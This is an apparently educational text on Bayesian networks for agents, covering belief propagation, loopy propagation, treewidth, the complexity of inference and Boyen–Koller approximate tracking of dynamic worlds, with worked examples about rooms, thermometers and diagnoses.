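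Both parts of the principle can fail. A gardener who puts a tent over the lawn will probably reset the sprinkler too, so two mechanisms change together because one person controls both. Organs that evolved together may also adjust to each other. The information part fails in any building with identical walls, because an agent that has learned how heat crosses one wall knows how it crosses the rest. This failure helps the agent, which can describe the row of thirty rooms with three numbers instead of 59. Friedman and colleagues design their objects for this kind of reuse, so that one model can describe every server of the same type in a computer network.

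Schölkopf and colleagues draw a further hypothesis from the principle, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only some of the causal factors. They say it has a precursor in Simon's criterion that causal structure stays the same when background conditions change. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeats the hypothesis in nearly the same words but calls it a principle. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) assumes it in order to work out which way arrows point. An agent can check the hypothesis only by observing what happens when something changes, because the causal and reversed networks fit data from a single unchanging environment equally well.

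### Links that matter only sometimes

Suppose somebody carries a thermometer around the thirty rooms. Its reading could depend on the temperature of any room, so it has 31 parents: the thermometer's location and all thirty temperatures. The table has 30 × 2³⁰ rows, or about 32 billion. But when the thermometer is in the kitchen, only the kitchen's temperature affects the reading, and the same is true of every other room, so sixty numbers are enough, two for each room.

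This kind of structure gets its name from *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013). The independence holds for some values of a variable and not for others. In the paper's example, a variable has three two-valued parents, but two of them stop mattering when the third is true, so the table needs five rows instead of eight. Boutilier and colleagues store such tables as trees of questions. For the thermometer, the first question is which room it is in, and the second is whether that room is warm. Once the agent knows which room the thermometer is in, it can delete the arrows from the other 29 rooms and apply d-separation to the simpler graph.

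With one extra branch, a tree can also describe the heat sensor from the previous section, which matters only during a fire. Friedman and colleagues use trees in the same way for processes that interact only occasionally. For example, a driver checks the cars on the left only when changing lanes. Boutilier and colleagues note, though, that in the worst case a tree can be exponentially larger than the shortest logical description of the same table.

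### Where the description stops being short

An effect with thirty two-valued causes needs a table of more than a billion rows, even if the rest of the network is simple. A common shortcut, the "noisy-OR" rule, assumes that each cause that is present has an independent chance of producing the effect, as with Harry's cold and allergy. Thirty causes then need thirty numbers, plus one for the chance that something else produces the effect. The rule is wrong for fuel and sparks, because neither works without the other. Another shortcut works if the effect depends only on how many causes are present, as in the model magnet of the previous section. The table then needs only 31 rows, one for each count from 0 to 30.

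Hidden common causes are a bigger problem because leaving them out can greatly increase how many numbers a network needs. For the thirty rooms heated by one boiler, a network that includes the boiler needs 61 numbers, one for the boiler and two for each room. An exact network for the rooms alone generally needs an arrow between every pair of rooms, and therefore 2³⁰ − 1 numbers. Even if the agent knows about the boiler, the rooms still need all those numbers among themselves if it adds the boiler last, with arrows running from the rooms to the boiler.

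A hidden cause can also make an agent misjudge the effects of its own actions, but the agent can sometimes use the graph to correct for this. If nobody has recorded the season, the agent can still work out how switching on the sprinkler affects the pavement. It finds the chance of a wet pavement with the sprinkler on, both with and without rain, and averages the two according to how often it rains. Averaging over rain in this way blocks the only misleading path, which runs from the sprinkler through the season and rain to the pavement. Pearl reports that efficient algorithms can determine from the graph whether passive observation is enough to predict the effect of an action. If it is not, the agent has to experiment.

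The product formula fails when there is feedback. Suppose room A matches room B with probability 0.9, and room B matches room A with probability 0.9, with an arrow in each direction. Multiplying the two tables gives 0.81 for each of the two states in which the rooms match and 0.01 for each of the other two. These add up to 1.64, but probabilities must add up to 1. A single arrow from A to B can still describe how often the rooms match at any one moment, but an agent that used it as a causal model would wrongly expect a heater in room B to have no effect on room A.

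Friedman and colleagues point out that such a circle often disappears on a finer time scale. For example, a client computer sends a request, a server answers, and the answer affects the next request. If the network has separate variables for each moment, all the arrows point forwards in time. The time steps must be short enough that the rooms don't affect each other within a step, so the agent needs more steps.

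Even a network that avoids all these problems can take a lot of computation to use. With the 59 numbers for the row of rooms, an agent can calculate the probability of any one state in 29 multiplications. But the chance that room 30 is warm is a sum over the 536,870,912 states in which it is warm. For a row, the agent can get the answer in a few dozen steps by working from one room to the next. For networks in general, updating probabilities is NP-hard even when the tables are short, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

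## Belief propagation: updating beliefs by local messages

Belief propagation updates an agent's probabilities by sending short lists of numbers, called messages, along the links of its network. Pearl introduced the method for tree-shaped networks in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982). Most AI systems of the time combined uncertain evidence by ad hoc rules, because many researchers thought a practical system could not obey all the laws of probability. Pearl showed that purely local updating on a tree can obey them exactly.

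### Three rooms and a thermometer

Rooms 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row. Room 1 is warm with probability 0.5, and each later room matches the one before with probability 0.8. A thermometer in room 3 is right with probability 0.9, and it reads warm. An agent can work backwards from the thermometer to find how likely room 1 is to be warm. Each pair of numbers below lists the value for a warm room first, then the value for a cold one.

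- **Thermometer to room 3:** (0.9, 0.1). These are the chances of a warm reading if room 3 is warm and if it is cold.
- **Room 3 to room 2:** (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = (0.74, 0.26). These are the chances of the same reading if room 2 is warm and if it is cold.
- **Room 2 to room 1:** (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) = (0.644, 0.356).

Multiplying the last message by the prior (0.5, 0.5) and rescaling the result to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.644 that room 1 is warm.

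The agent needs less computation because it can factor the sum, using the rule ab + ac = a(b + c). It sums over the two temperatures of room 3 once, stores the result as two numbers, and doesn't need to consider room 3 again. With thirty rooms in the row, this takes 29 small sums instead of one sum over 2²⁹ states.

### The steps on any tree

In Pearl's trees, every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each node stores two lists, with one number for each of its possible values. The list λ summarises the evidence from below the node, and the list q summarises everything from above it. When a node B with parent A updates, it goes through these steps:

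1. **Receive.** B collects a message r from each child and the current probabilities of A from its parent.
2. **Multiply.** For each value b, B multiplies the children's numbers for b together. The product is λ(b).
3. **Sum out the parent.** B divides the probabilities of A by the last message r′ that it sent to A, and sums over A's values: q(b) ∝ Σₐ P(b | a) × P(a) / r′(a).
4. **Combine.** B's new probabilities are λ(b) × q(b), rescaled to add up to 1.
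5. **Send.** B sends these probabilities to every child. To its parent it sends r(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) × λ(b).

The root uses its prior probabilities as q. An unobserved leaf has a λ of all ones, and an observed leaf has a λ with a one for the observed value and zeros elsewhere.

The division in the third step stops evidence from returning to where it came from. In the row of rooms, room 1's probability of 0.644 rests entirely on the message from room 2. Without the division, this number would count as independent evidence about room 2 and raise room 2's probability from 0.74 to 0.80. Room 1's probability would then rise too, and each further exchange would raise both probabilities with no new evidence. With the division, room 2 gets back (0.5, 0.5), which leaves its probability at 0.74.

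Two passes are enough to compute the exact probability of every variable. The first goes from the leaves to the root and computes every λ, and the second goes from the root to the leaves and computes every q. Pearl proves this in the same order. The λ of a leaf is correct by definition. If the λ of every child of a node is correct, then the node's λ is correct too, because its children's branches are independent of each other once its value is known. The root's probabilities are therefore correct, and the same reasoning from the root down shows that every q is correct.

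The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Pearl counts 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications per update for a node with n values and m children. A room that is either warm or cold, with one neighbour below it, therefore needs 14 multiplications per update. Two passes over thirty rooms take at most 840 multiplications and give the probability for every room.

The nodes can also update in any order, or all at once, without central control. If every node has its own processor, updating all at once on a tree takes time equal to the length of the longest path. On a single processor, it wastes computation. In *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs*, Murphy and Weiss (2013) compare it with ordered passes along a chain. By their count, thirty rooms need 58 messages in two ordered passes, but about thirty times as many if every room sends to both neighbours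 in every round.

For an agent with little memory, the most useful property of a tree is that every link divides it into two parts. The message sent across a link summarizes all the evidence on one side that is relevant to the other. If a single door connects a wing of 500 rooms and 500 thermometers to the rest of a building, two numbers at the door summarize everything the wing's readings imply about the rest of the building.

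### Nodes with several parents

In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), Pearl later gave a version for polytrees, networks in which a node may have several parents but only one path connects any two nodes. In a polytree, a node's message to one parent depends on the messages it has received from its other parents, which is how message passing produces explaining away.

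In the previous section's example, Harry is sneezing, and his priors for a cold and an allergic reaction are both 0.08. The message from the sneeze to the cold contains the probability of sneezing with a cold and the probability without one, each averaged over whether he is having an allergic reaction. This gives (0.907, 0.072), which raises the probability of a cold to 0.52. Once Harry learns that he is having an allergic reaction, the message changes to (0.99, 0.9). The two numbers are now almost equal, so the sneeze is hardly any evidence of a cold, and the probability falls back to 0.087.

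The average runs over every combination of the other parents' values, so the computation needed for a message doubles with each extra two-valued parent. The noisy-OR rule has a formula that avoids this doubling.

### How far evidence reaches

In the row of rooms, the thermometer shifts the belief about room 3 away from 0.5 by 0.4, room 2 by 0.24 and room 1 by 0.144. Each wall multiplies the shift by 0.6, which is the chance that neighbours match minus the chance that they differ. Ten rooms from room 3, the shift is only 0.0024. This fading with distance, called correlation decay, lets an agent ignore distant evidence with an error it can calculate in advance.

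Suppose the row has 10,000 rooms, each with a thermometer, and the agent wants to know about one in the middle. Even knowing the state of a room eight doors away for certain would change the answer by less than 0.01, whatever the thermometers in between read. The agent can therefore use only the middle room and the seven nearest on each side, and be wrong by less than 0.02. It needs the readings from just these 15 rooms however long the row is, so a longer row requires no more computation.

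Evidence reaches further when the links are stronger. If neighbours match with probability 0.99, each link multiplies the effect by 0.98, and a single thermometer has to be 183 rooms away before its effect drops below 0.01. If neighbours always match, the effect does not shrink with distance.

Whether an agent can ignore distant rooms also depends on how many there are at each distance. Suppose each room leads to two more, so that 256 rooms lie eight steps from the entrance hall, and neighbours again match with probability 0.8. One thermometer reading at that distance barely changes the probability that the hall is warm, but if all 256 read warm, that probability is 0.87. Adding more levels barely lowers this figure, because the number of rooms doubles at each step while each room's influence shrinks only to 0.6 of its previous value. The same problem arises with gravity. An agent can safely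 ignore everything beyond some distance only if influence shrinks faster than the number of sources grows.

### Loops and treewidth

If four rooms A, B, C and D form a square, with A and D at opposite corners, evidence from D reaches A through both B and C. The two messages are not independent, so multiplying them gives the wrong answer. Variable elimination gives the exact answer. The agent picks a variable, multiplies all the tables that include it, sums over its values, and replaces the old tables with the result. Eliminating D leaves a four-entry table over B and C, so the agent now has to consider these two rooms together even though they share no wall.

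The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables. For the thirty rooms heated by one boiler, eliminating the boiler first leaves a table over all thirty rooms, with about a billion entries, whereas eliminating the rooms first never requires a table with more than two variables. Murphy and Weiss point out that finding the best order is NP-hard, although simple greedy rules often do as well as an exhaustive search.

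Variable elimination answers one question at a time. To get all the probabilities in two passes, as on a tree, an agent can turn the network into a junction tree, whose nodes are groups of variables:

1. Link any two parents that share a child, and then ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Turn each clique (a group in which every variable has a link to every other, and which no further variable could join) into a single node.
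4. Join the cliques into a tree, so that any variable in two cliques also appears in every clique between them.

In the square, adding a link between B and C gives the cliques {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. The message between them is a table over the variables they share, B and C, so it has four numbers.

Treewidth measures how large the cliques have to be. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) defines it as the size of the largest clique minus one, when the added links are chosen to keep that clique as small as possible. A row of rooms has a treewidth of 1, a single loop has 2, and thirty rooms that all affect each other have 29. If each variable has a limited number of values, the time for exact inference grows exponentially with treewidth but only in proportion to the number of variables.

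Square grids fall between these extremes. In a grid of 20 by 20 rooms, an agent can eliminate the rooms row by row, keeping a joint table for only the twenty or so rooms on the boundary between the finished part and the rest. Each table has about 2²⁰ entries, or a million, which a laptop can handle. A joint table for all 400 rooms would have 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, a number with 121 digits. But a 40-by-40 grid requires tables of about a trillion entries, so the computation still grows exponentially with the grid's side. A building 20 rooms wide and 1,000 long is much easier than the 40-by-40 grid, because it takes only fifty times as much computation as the 20-by-20 one.

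Small interfaces between modules keep treewidth low even if the modules are densely connected inside. Suppose there are 100 flats, each with ten rooms that all affect each other, and each room has two possible states. The flats are connected in a tree, and each connection links one room in a flat to one room in the next. The agent needs a table of 1,024 entries for each flat and one of four entries for each connection, or about 103,000 entries for 1,000 rooms.

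A network can also be sparse and still have a high treewidth. On the street with random telephone lines, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of houses, so exact inference soon becomes infeasible. An agent needs small interfaces between large parts of the world, and having few links per variable does not guarantee them.

### What no algorithm can do

Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. One such puzzle has thirty unknowns, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The network represents each unknown as a fair coin toss. Each condition has its own variable, which is true when the tosses satisfy that condition, and a chain of further variables checks whether all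 the conditions hold. Every variable's probability table is short. The probability that all the conditions hold is the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰, so determining whether it is above zero also determines whether the puzzle has a solution. No known method does this quickly for all such puzzles.

*A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) explains that the result applies only to the worst case for algorithms that accept any network and any set of observations. Much faster algorithms exist for trees and other special classes of network.

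Approximating these probabilities is also hard. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed error below 0.5 when estimating a probability given some evidence, unless P = NP (fast methods exist for all NP problems). Always answering 0.5 is enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.5. The result holds even with a single observed variable and at most three parents per node. Under a similar assumption that most experts accept, it also holds for algorithms that use random numbers and may occasionally fail.

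This result depends on the observation. Without observations, an agent can simulate the network from the top down and count how often room 30 comes out warm. With 50,000 simulations, the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time, however many rooms there are. Once the agent has observations, it has to throw away every simulation that doesn't match them. If those observations had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, it keeps about one simulation in a billion.

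Dagum and Luby also found a positive result in 1997. A sampling algorithm can give good estimates quickly if no variable's parents can change the probability of any of its values by too large a ratio. In the row of rooms, a neighbour can change the chance of warmth from 0.2 to 0.8, a ratio of 4, and the ratio for the thermometer is 9. Kwisthout points out that the algorithm also needs a limit on the number of observed variables. Without one, the problem is NP-hard again however close to 1 the ratios are. That makes sense, since a hundred unreliable thermometers in one room can together be as good as a perfect one. Huggins is therefore too optimistic in concluding that determinism is "the enemy" and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random.

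*Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) instead uses a sampling method whose running time depends on the product of such ratios over the whole network. For thirty rooms in a row, each matching the next with probability 0.8, the product before any observations is 4²⁹, about 3 × 10¹⁷, although exact inference in this network is trivial. If the probability is 0.51, the product is only about 3. Weak links and low treewidth are therefore separate reasons why inference can be easy, and a network may have one without the other.

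Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed that low treewidth is close to necessary for efficient exact inference. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It says that for some constant c greater than 1, solving logic puzzles like the one above with n unknowns takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. Under this assumption, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when treewidth is unlimited, and treewidth must appear in the exponent of the running time, up to a logarithmic factor.

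Kwisthout and colleagues add that an algorithm might do better on particular networks by using another feature of their structure. The model magnet from earlier is an example. With 1,000 tiny magnets, its treewidth is 999, but an agent that only counts how many point up can sum over 1,001 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Low treewidth is necessary for a general-purpose method, but an agent may not need it if it knows more about its world than the graph shows.

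*Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) points out that these results only indicate that the desired accuracy is out of reach for some specific models. Approximation can still be useful to an agent, because the model of its own world may not be one of them.

### Ignoring the loops

The simplest approximation, now known as loopy belief propagation, is to run Pearl's algorithm as if the network had no loops. Pearl warned that messages might circulate indefinitely, and that even if they settled down, the resulting probabilities would not be correct. He still recommended the method as an approximation.

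On the square of rooms, loopy propagation counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the probability of each state is proportional to a product with one factor for each wall, 0.8 if the two rooms match and 0.2 if they don't. Room A has a thermometer that is right with probability 0.9 and reads warm, and there is no other evidence. Warm and cold are otherwise interchangeable, so the correct probability that A is warm is 0.9. But the message (0.9, 0.1) leaves A in both directions, travels round the square, and comes back from each side as (0.552, 0.448). The algorithm combines these two messages with the thermometer reading as if they were independent evidence, which raises the probability to 0.932. After a few more rounds, it settles at 0.933.

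The division in Pearl's third step can't prevent this. It removes only what a node has just sent to a neighbour, and here A's evidence returns by another route.

The size of the error depends on how much of the message survives the trip. These are the final probabilities for room A in loops of different kinds:

| Rooms in the loop | Factor for matching neighbours | Loopy belief | Correct probability |
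|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.970 | 0.9 |

The error is small when loops are long and links are weak, for the same reason that distant evidence fades along a row. Strong links in a short loop make the agent badly overconfident. In the third row of the table, the agent puts its chance of being wrong at 0.6 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

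*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) summarises some theory for networks with one loop. The messages always settle unless all the tables are deterministic, and the faster they settle, the smaller the error. If the variables have two values, the loopy belief for any variable in the loop is on the correct side of 0.5, however exaggerated it is, so an agent that only has to decide whether a room in the loop is more likely warm than cold will decide correctly. These guarantees do not carry over to networks with many loops.

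### An experiment on four networks

Much of the interest in loopy propagation came from turbo codes, a way of sending data over a noisy channel at close to the highest rate that is theoretically possible. Their decoding algorithm turned out to be loopy propagation. Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether it would work as well elsewhere, so they compared its results with exact probabilities on four networks with many loops:

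- **Pyramid**, a layered network like those used in image analysis, with random tables.
- **Toy diagnosis**, a small network of diseases and symptoms with random links.
- **ALARM**, a network that medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care.
- **QMR-DT**, a real diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

On the first three networks, the messages always converged, after an average of 10.2, 8.65 and 14.55 rounds respectively, and the beliefs were close to the exact ones. A sampling method did rather poorly on ALARM with 200 samples and needed 1,000 to improve considerably. Many of the loops in these networks were short, so the method does not require long loops.

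On QMR-DT, however, loopy propagation did not converge for any of the four patients for whom exact answers were available. The probability of nearly every disease alternated between two very different values, in some cases 0 and 1.

The oscillation depended on the priors and link weights, not on the size of the network. In QMR-DT, a typical disease has a prior probability of about one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate beliefs. When they gave the toy network small priors, it began to oscillate. Small weights on the links between diseases and symptoms had the same effect, so weak links do not guarantee convergence. The researchers suspected that unusual evidence caused the oscillation, since patients with many symptoms are rare when diseases are rare. But unusual evidence did not make the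 pyramid network oscillate, and they left the cause open.

A smaller example suggests one possible cause. Suppose two diseases each have a prior of 0.001, each causes any of three symptoms with probability 0.1, and nothing else causes these symptoms. A patient has all three. The exact probability of each disease is 0.50, since one of them must be present and both together are unlikely. Now let the diseases and the symptoms take turns sending messages:

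1. Both diseases start out very unlikely. Each symptom needs a cause, and the other disease is an unlikely one, so the messages push both diseases to nearly 1.
2. Now each disease seems to explain the symptoms fully. The messages to the other become almost uninformative, and both fall to below 0.01.
3. With both unlikely again, the cycle repeats and never settles.

With priors of 0.5, loopy propagation on the same network converges to 0.905, while the exact answer is 0.887. Each link from disease to symptom is weak in both versions. But once the agent has seen the symptoms, the diseases become competing explanations and depend strongly on each other, because a symptom can't occur without a cause. To predict whether loopy propagation will work, an agent therefore has to check how strongly its variables depend on each other after its observations, as well as the probability tables.

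Simple fixes for oscillation had mixed results. Averaging the two values a belief oscillated between gave very poor estimates. Murphy and colleagues also tried damping, which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the new and old ones. With a weight of 0.1 on the old message, three of the four QMR-DT cases converged, but several of the resulting beliefs were quite wrong. Damping worked better when Murphy and Weiss tried it on a model of freeway traffic at ten locations. Beliefs also oscillated there without damping, and the same weight made them considerably more accurate.

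In all these experiments, beliefs that converged without damping were good approximations. Murphy and colleagues suggest that an agent could use convergence as a test, because oscillation shows up after a few rounds. The test is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since beliefs in the square of four rooms with strong links converge to 0.994 instead of the correct 0.9.

An agent can avoid that error by treating the four rooms as one node with sixteen values, as a junction tree would, and using loopy propagation only between such groups. Its tables then grow exponentially with the size of a group but not with the size of the building. In a nearly decomposable world, the strong short loops lie inside the modules, and the loops that remain pass through weak links. Grouping would help much less in a network where diseases of every kind share findings, because competing causes would often be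 in different groups.

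## Tracking a world that changes over time

Belief propagation deals with a single moment, but most agents have to update their beliefs as the world changes. A dynamic Bayesian network represents a changing world with a copy of every variable for each time step. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its next value based on the current values of a few variables. If the rules stay the same over time, the same tables can be used for every step.

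The agent's belief state is its probability distribution over the present state of the world. To update it, the agent uses the tables to project it one step forward, then conditions it on the new observation. The agent can then discard the old observations, because the belief state already contains everything in them that matters for the future. But sparse tables do surprisingly little to keep the description of the belief state short.

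### How correlations spread

Suppose a draught blows along a row of three rooms, from room 1 towards room 3. At each step, each room has a 0.4 chance that somebody resets it at random, with warm and cold equally likely. Otherwise, room 1 keeps its temperature. Rooms 2 and 3 keep theirs with probability 0.4 and take on that of the previous room with probability 0.2. The network for three steps looks like this, with every line pointing to the right:

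```
start        step 1       step 2       step 3

room 1 ----> room 1 ----> room 1 ----> room 1
        \            \            \
          \            \            \
room 2 ----> room 2 ----> room 2 ----> room 2
        \            \            \
          \            \            \
room 3 ----> room 3 ----> room 3 ----> room 3
```

The rooms start out independent, each warm with probability 0.5. The table shows how correlated they become, measured as the chance that two rooms match minus the chance that they differ:

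| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| Rooms 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

Room 1 never affects room 3 directly. By step 2, however, room 3 may have received room 1's starting temperature through room 2, and room 1 may still have that temperature. From then on, every pair of rooms is correlated. In a row of thirty rooms, it takes 29 steps for every pair to become correlated. The tables for that row contain only 118 numbers, but the exact belief state after those steps needs 2³⁰ − 1.

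Observations speed this up. If a thermometer in room 2 reads warm at step 1, the warmth may have come from room 1 or have been in room 2 all along. Evidence for one explanation makes the other less likely, so rooms 1 and 3 become dependent a step early. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) describes a network with few links in which all the variables are correlated by step 3, or by step 2 if the agent observes something. An exact message-passing algorithm has the same problem. *Decayed MCMC Filtering* (Marthi, Pasula and colleagues, 2013) points out that the treewidth of the network grows with each added time step until it reaches the number of variables.

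Agents that can watch the interface between modules are an exception. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an observer sees every signal that passes between two interacting systems, and its beliefs about their internal states start out independent, those beliefs stay independent. Suppose two machines with ten internal states each take turns sending each other one of two messages. By the paper's formulas, a joint belief needs 199 numbers and separate beliefs need 28. An observer who knows only that a message passed, not which one, may lose this advantage. Most agents see much less than the whole interface, so they have to approximate.

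### Keeping the beliefs separate

Boyen and Koller's algorithm divides the variables into clusters and keeps a separate belief about each. In the row of three rooms, each room can be a cluster. Suppose the agent thinks room 1 is warm with probability 0.9 and rooms 2 and 3 are each warm with probability 0.5.

1. **Push forward.** The agent treats its beliefs as independent and applies the tables for one step. Room 1 is now warm with probability 0.74 and room 2 with probability 0.58. The chance that both are warm is 0.44.
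2. **Project.** The agent keeps the probability for each room and discards the rest. Its beliefs now imply that both rooms are warm with probability 0.74 × 0.58 = 0.43.
3. **Condition.** A thermometer in room 2, which is right with probability 0.9, reads warm. The belief about room 2 rises to 0.93, and the belief about room 1 stays at 0.74.

The reading should also have raised the belief about room 1 slightly, to 0.755, because room 2's warmth may have come from room 1. The agent missed this because it had already discarded the correlation. In their 1998 paper, Boyen and Koller conditioned on the reading before discarding correlations, which gives 0.755 here. In their 1999 paper, they discarded correlations first. In both versions, the rooms still affect each other, since room 1's present temperature helps determine the agent's next belief about room 2.

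Clusters can contain several variables. Ten clusters of three rooms need 70 numbers instead of a billion. To update these beliefs for the next time step, the agent runs exact message passing on a junction tree that covers two time steps. The computation therefore depends on the size of the largest clique in that tree, not on how long the agent has been watching. If one variable affects another within the same step, both have to be in the same cluster.

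### Why the errors do not pile up

An agent that watches for a thousand steps makes a thousand projections, and each one adds an error. The world's randomness keeps these errors from building up indefinitely. Every time somebody resets a room, the agent's old mistakes about that room stop mattering.

Boyen and Koller measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact belief p to the approximate belief q:

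D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

It is zero if the two beliefs are the same, and infinite if q rules out a state that p allows. If a room is warm with probability 0.5, an agent that puts the chance at 0.57 has an error of 0.01, and one that puts it at 0.81 has an error of 0.25. They chose this measure because conditioning on an observation never increases it on average. Conditioning can enormously increase the straight-line distance between two beliefs.

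The mixing rate measures how quickly a cluster loses information about its past. Each present state gives a probability to each of the cluster's next values. The overlap between two present states is the sum, over all next values, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the mixing rate is the smallest overlap between any two present states. If room 1 is warm now, it will next be warm with probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2. If it is cold now, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The room has only these two states, so its mixing rate is their overlap, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is also the chance that somebody resets the room. Rooms 2 and 3 have the same mixing rate.

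Boyen and Koller proved that pushing both beliefs one step forward shrinks the divergence between them by a factor of at least 1 − g, where

g = (smallest cluster mixing rate / r)^q

Here r is the largest number of clusters that any one cluster depends on, and q is the largest number that any one cluster influences. Both counts include the cluster itself. In the row of three rooms, room 2 depends on rooms 1 and 2 and influences rooms 2 and 3, so r = q = 2 and g = (0.4/2)² = 0.04.

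This limits the total error. If each projection adds an error of at most e, the newest error is at most e, the one before it has shrunk to at most (1 − g)e, the one before that to at most (1 − g)²e, and so on. However long the agent watches, these errors add up to less than e/g. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.04, the expected error stays below 0.25. This is an average over everything the agent might observe, so the error can be much larger for a while after a very unlikely series of observations, before shrinking again.

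The error in the three-room example stays far below this limit. Without thermometers, each projection adds at most 0.017 to the error, which gives a limit of 0.42, but the actual error levels off at 0.018. In the long run, each step removes about 93 per cent of the existing error, compared with the 4 per cent that the theorem guarantees.

The theorem needs separate clusters. Suppose thirty independent rooms each change temperature with probability 0.1 at every step. Each room has a mixing rate of 0.2, but the mixing rate of the whole building is at most 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. If one belief has every room warm and another has every room cold, a single step will barely bring them closer. Boyen and Koller showed that the building's low mixing rate doesn't matter if the approximate belief treats the clusters as independent, even if the exact belief does not. The projection that makes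 the clusters independent causes the errors, but it also allows a good guarantee that they will fade.

Outgoing links reduce g much more than incoming ones. In the example, doubling r from 2 to 4 lowers g from 0.04 to 0.01, while doubling q instead lowers it to 0.0016. A cluster that influences many others leaves traces of its old state in all of them, and g depends on the chance that every trace disappears. For the boiler that heats thirty rooms, q is 31. With mixing rates of 0.4 and r = 2, g is then about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small for the guarantee to be useful.

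### Measurements on traffic and water

Boyen and Koller tested the algorithm on a network for monitoring freeway traffic. Its belief state has ten variables, which fall roughly into two weakly interacting groups of five. The researchers generated observations from the network itself and compared the approximate beliefs with the exact ones, using three ways of dividing the variables:

| Cluster sizes | Speed-up | Average error | g |
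|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 15 times | 0.0006 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 2, 4 and 1 | 20 times | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3, 3 and 4, ignoring the structure | 20 times | 0.13 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With two clusters of five, an update took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. On a typical run of 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007, peaked at 0.065, and showed no sign of growing. Clusters that cut across the network's structure made the average error about 200 times larger and the speed-up only slightly bigger.

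The formula for g gives almost no useful guarantee here. Even if each projection added only 0.0001, the limit e/g for the best clustering would be 2,500. The formula does help to compare clusterings, since the clusters that ignore the structure also have by far the lowest g. The measurements are therefore good evidence for the algorithm but not for the numbers in its guarantee. The networks were also small enough to track exactly, because exact answers were needed for comparison.

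On a second network, for a water purification plant, the algorithm was 31 times faster than exact tracking, and its error averaged 0.006 over 3,000 steps. Observations made the error fluctuate more but usually lowered its average, an effect the theorem does not account for.

An agent that learns its tables from data saves even more time, because it has to track the same history repeatedly. In Boyen and Koller's *Approximate Learning of Dynamic Models*, each round of learning on the traffic network took 138 minutes with exact beliefs and 6 minutes with two clusters of five. The resulting models were almost equally good. To estimate what had happened at a given moment, the learner could also ignore all observations more than four steps later without any loss of quality, but using no later observations gave clearly worse models.

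### What each projection loses

In 1998, Boyen and Koller had only an informal argument that weak interaction keeps the new error small. A year later, they expressed the loss from a projection in terms of mutual information. The mutual information between two groups of variables is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the product of their separate distributions, so it is zero when the groups are independent. If the clusters are split into two groups, and each group is split again until only single clusters remain, the loss is the sum of the mutual information between the two groups at each split.

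When each of the three rooms is warm with probability 0.5, separating room 1 from the other two loses 0.0073 and separating room 2 from room 3 loses 0.0032, for a total of 0.0105. This total is the difference between the projection and the agent's own belief just before it, whereas e is the difference between the same two beliefs measured relative to the exact belief, which the agent doesn't have. Boyen and Koller expected the two figures to be close if the approximation is already good. In this example, e is 0.017, so the figure the agent can compute is more than a third too low.

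They also proved an upper limit on each mutual information that approaches zero as the interaction gets weaker. If two groups with N joint states start a step independent, the mutual information after the step is at most 3 × ln N × (1 − m), where m is the smallest overlap, in either direction, between the distributions of one group's next values when only the other group's present state differs. For rooms 1 and 2, N is 4 and m is 0.8, so the limit is 0.83. The true value is 0.0072, and two variables with two values each can't share more than 0.69. The theorem shows that weak enough links do little harm, but the limit is too loose for an agent to judge whether its own links are weak enough.

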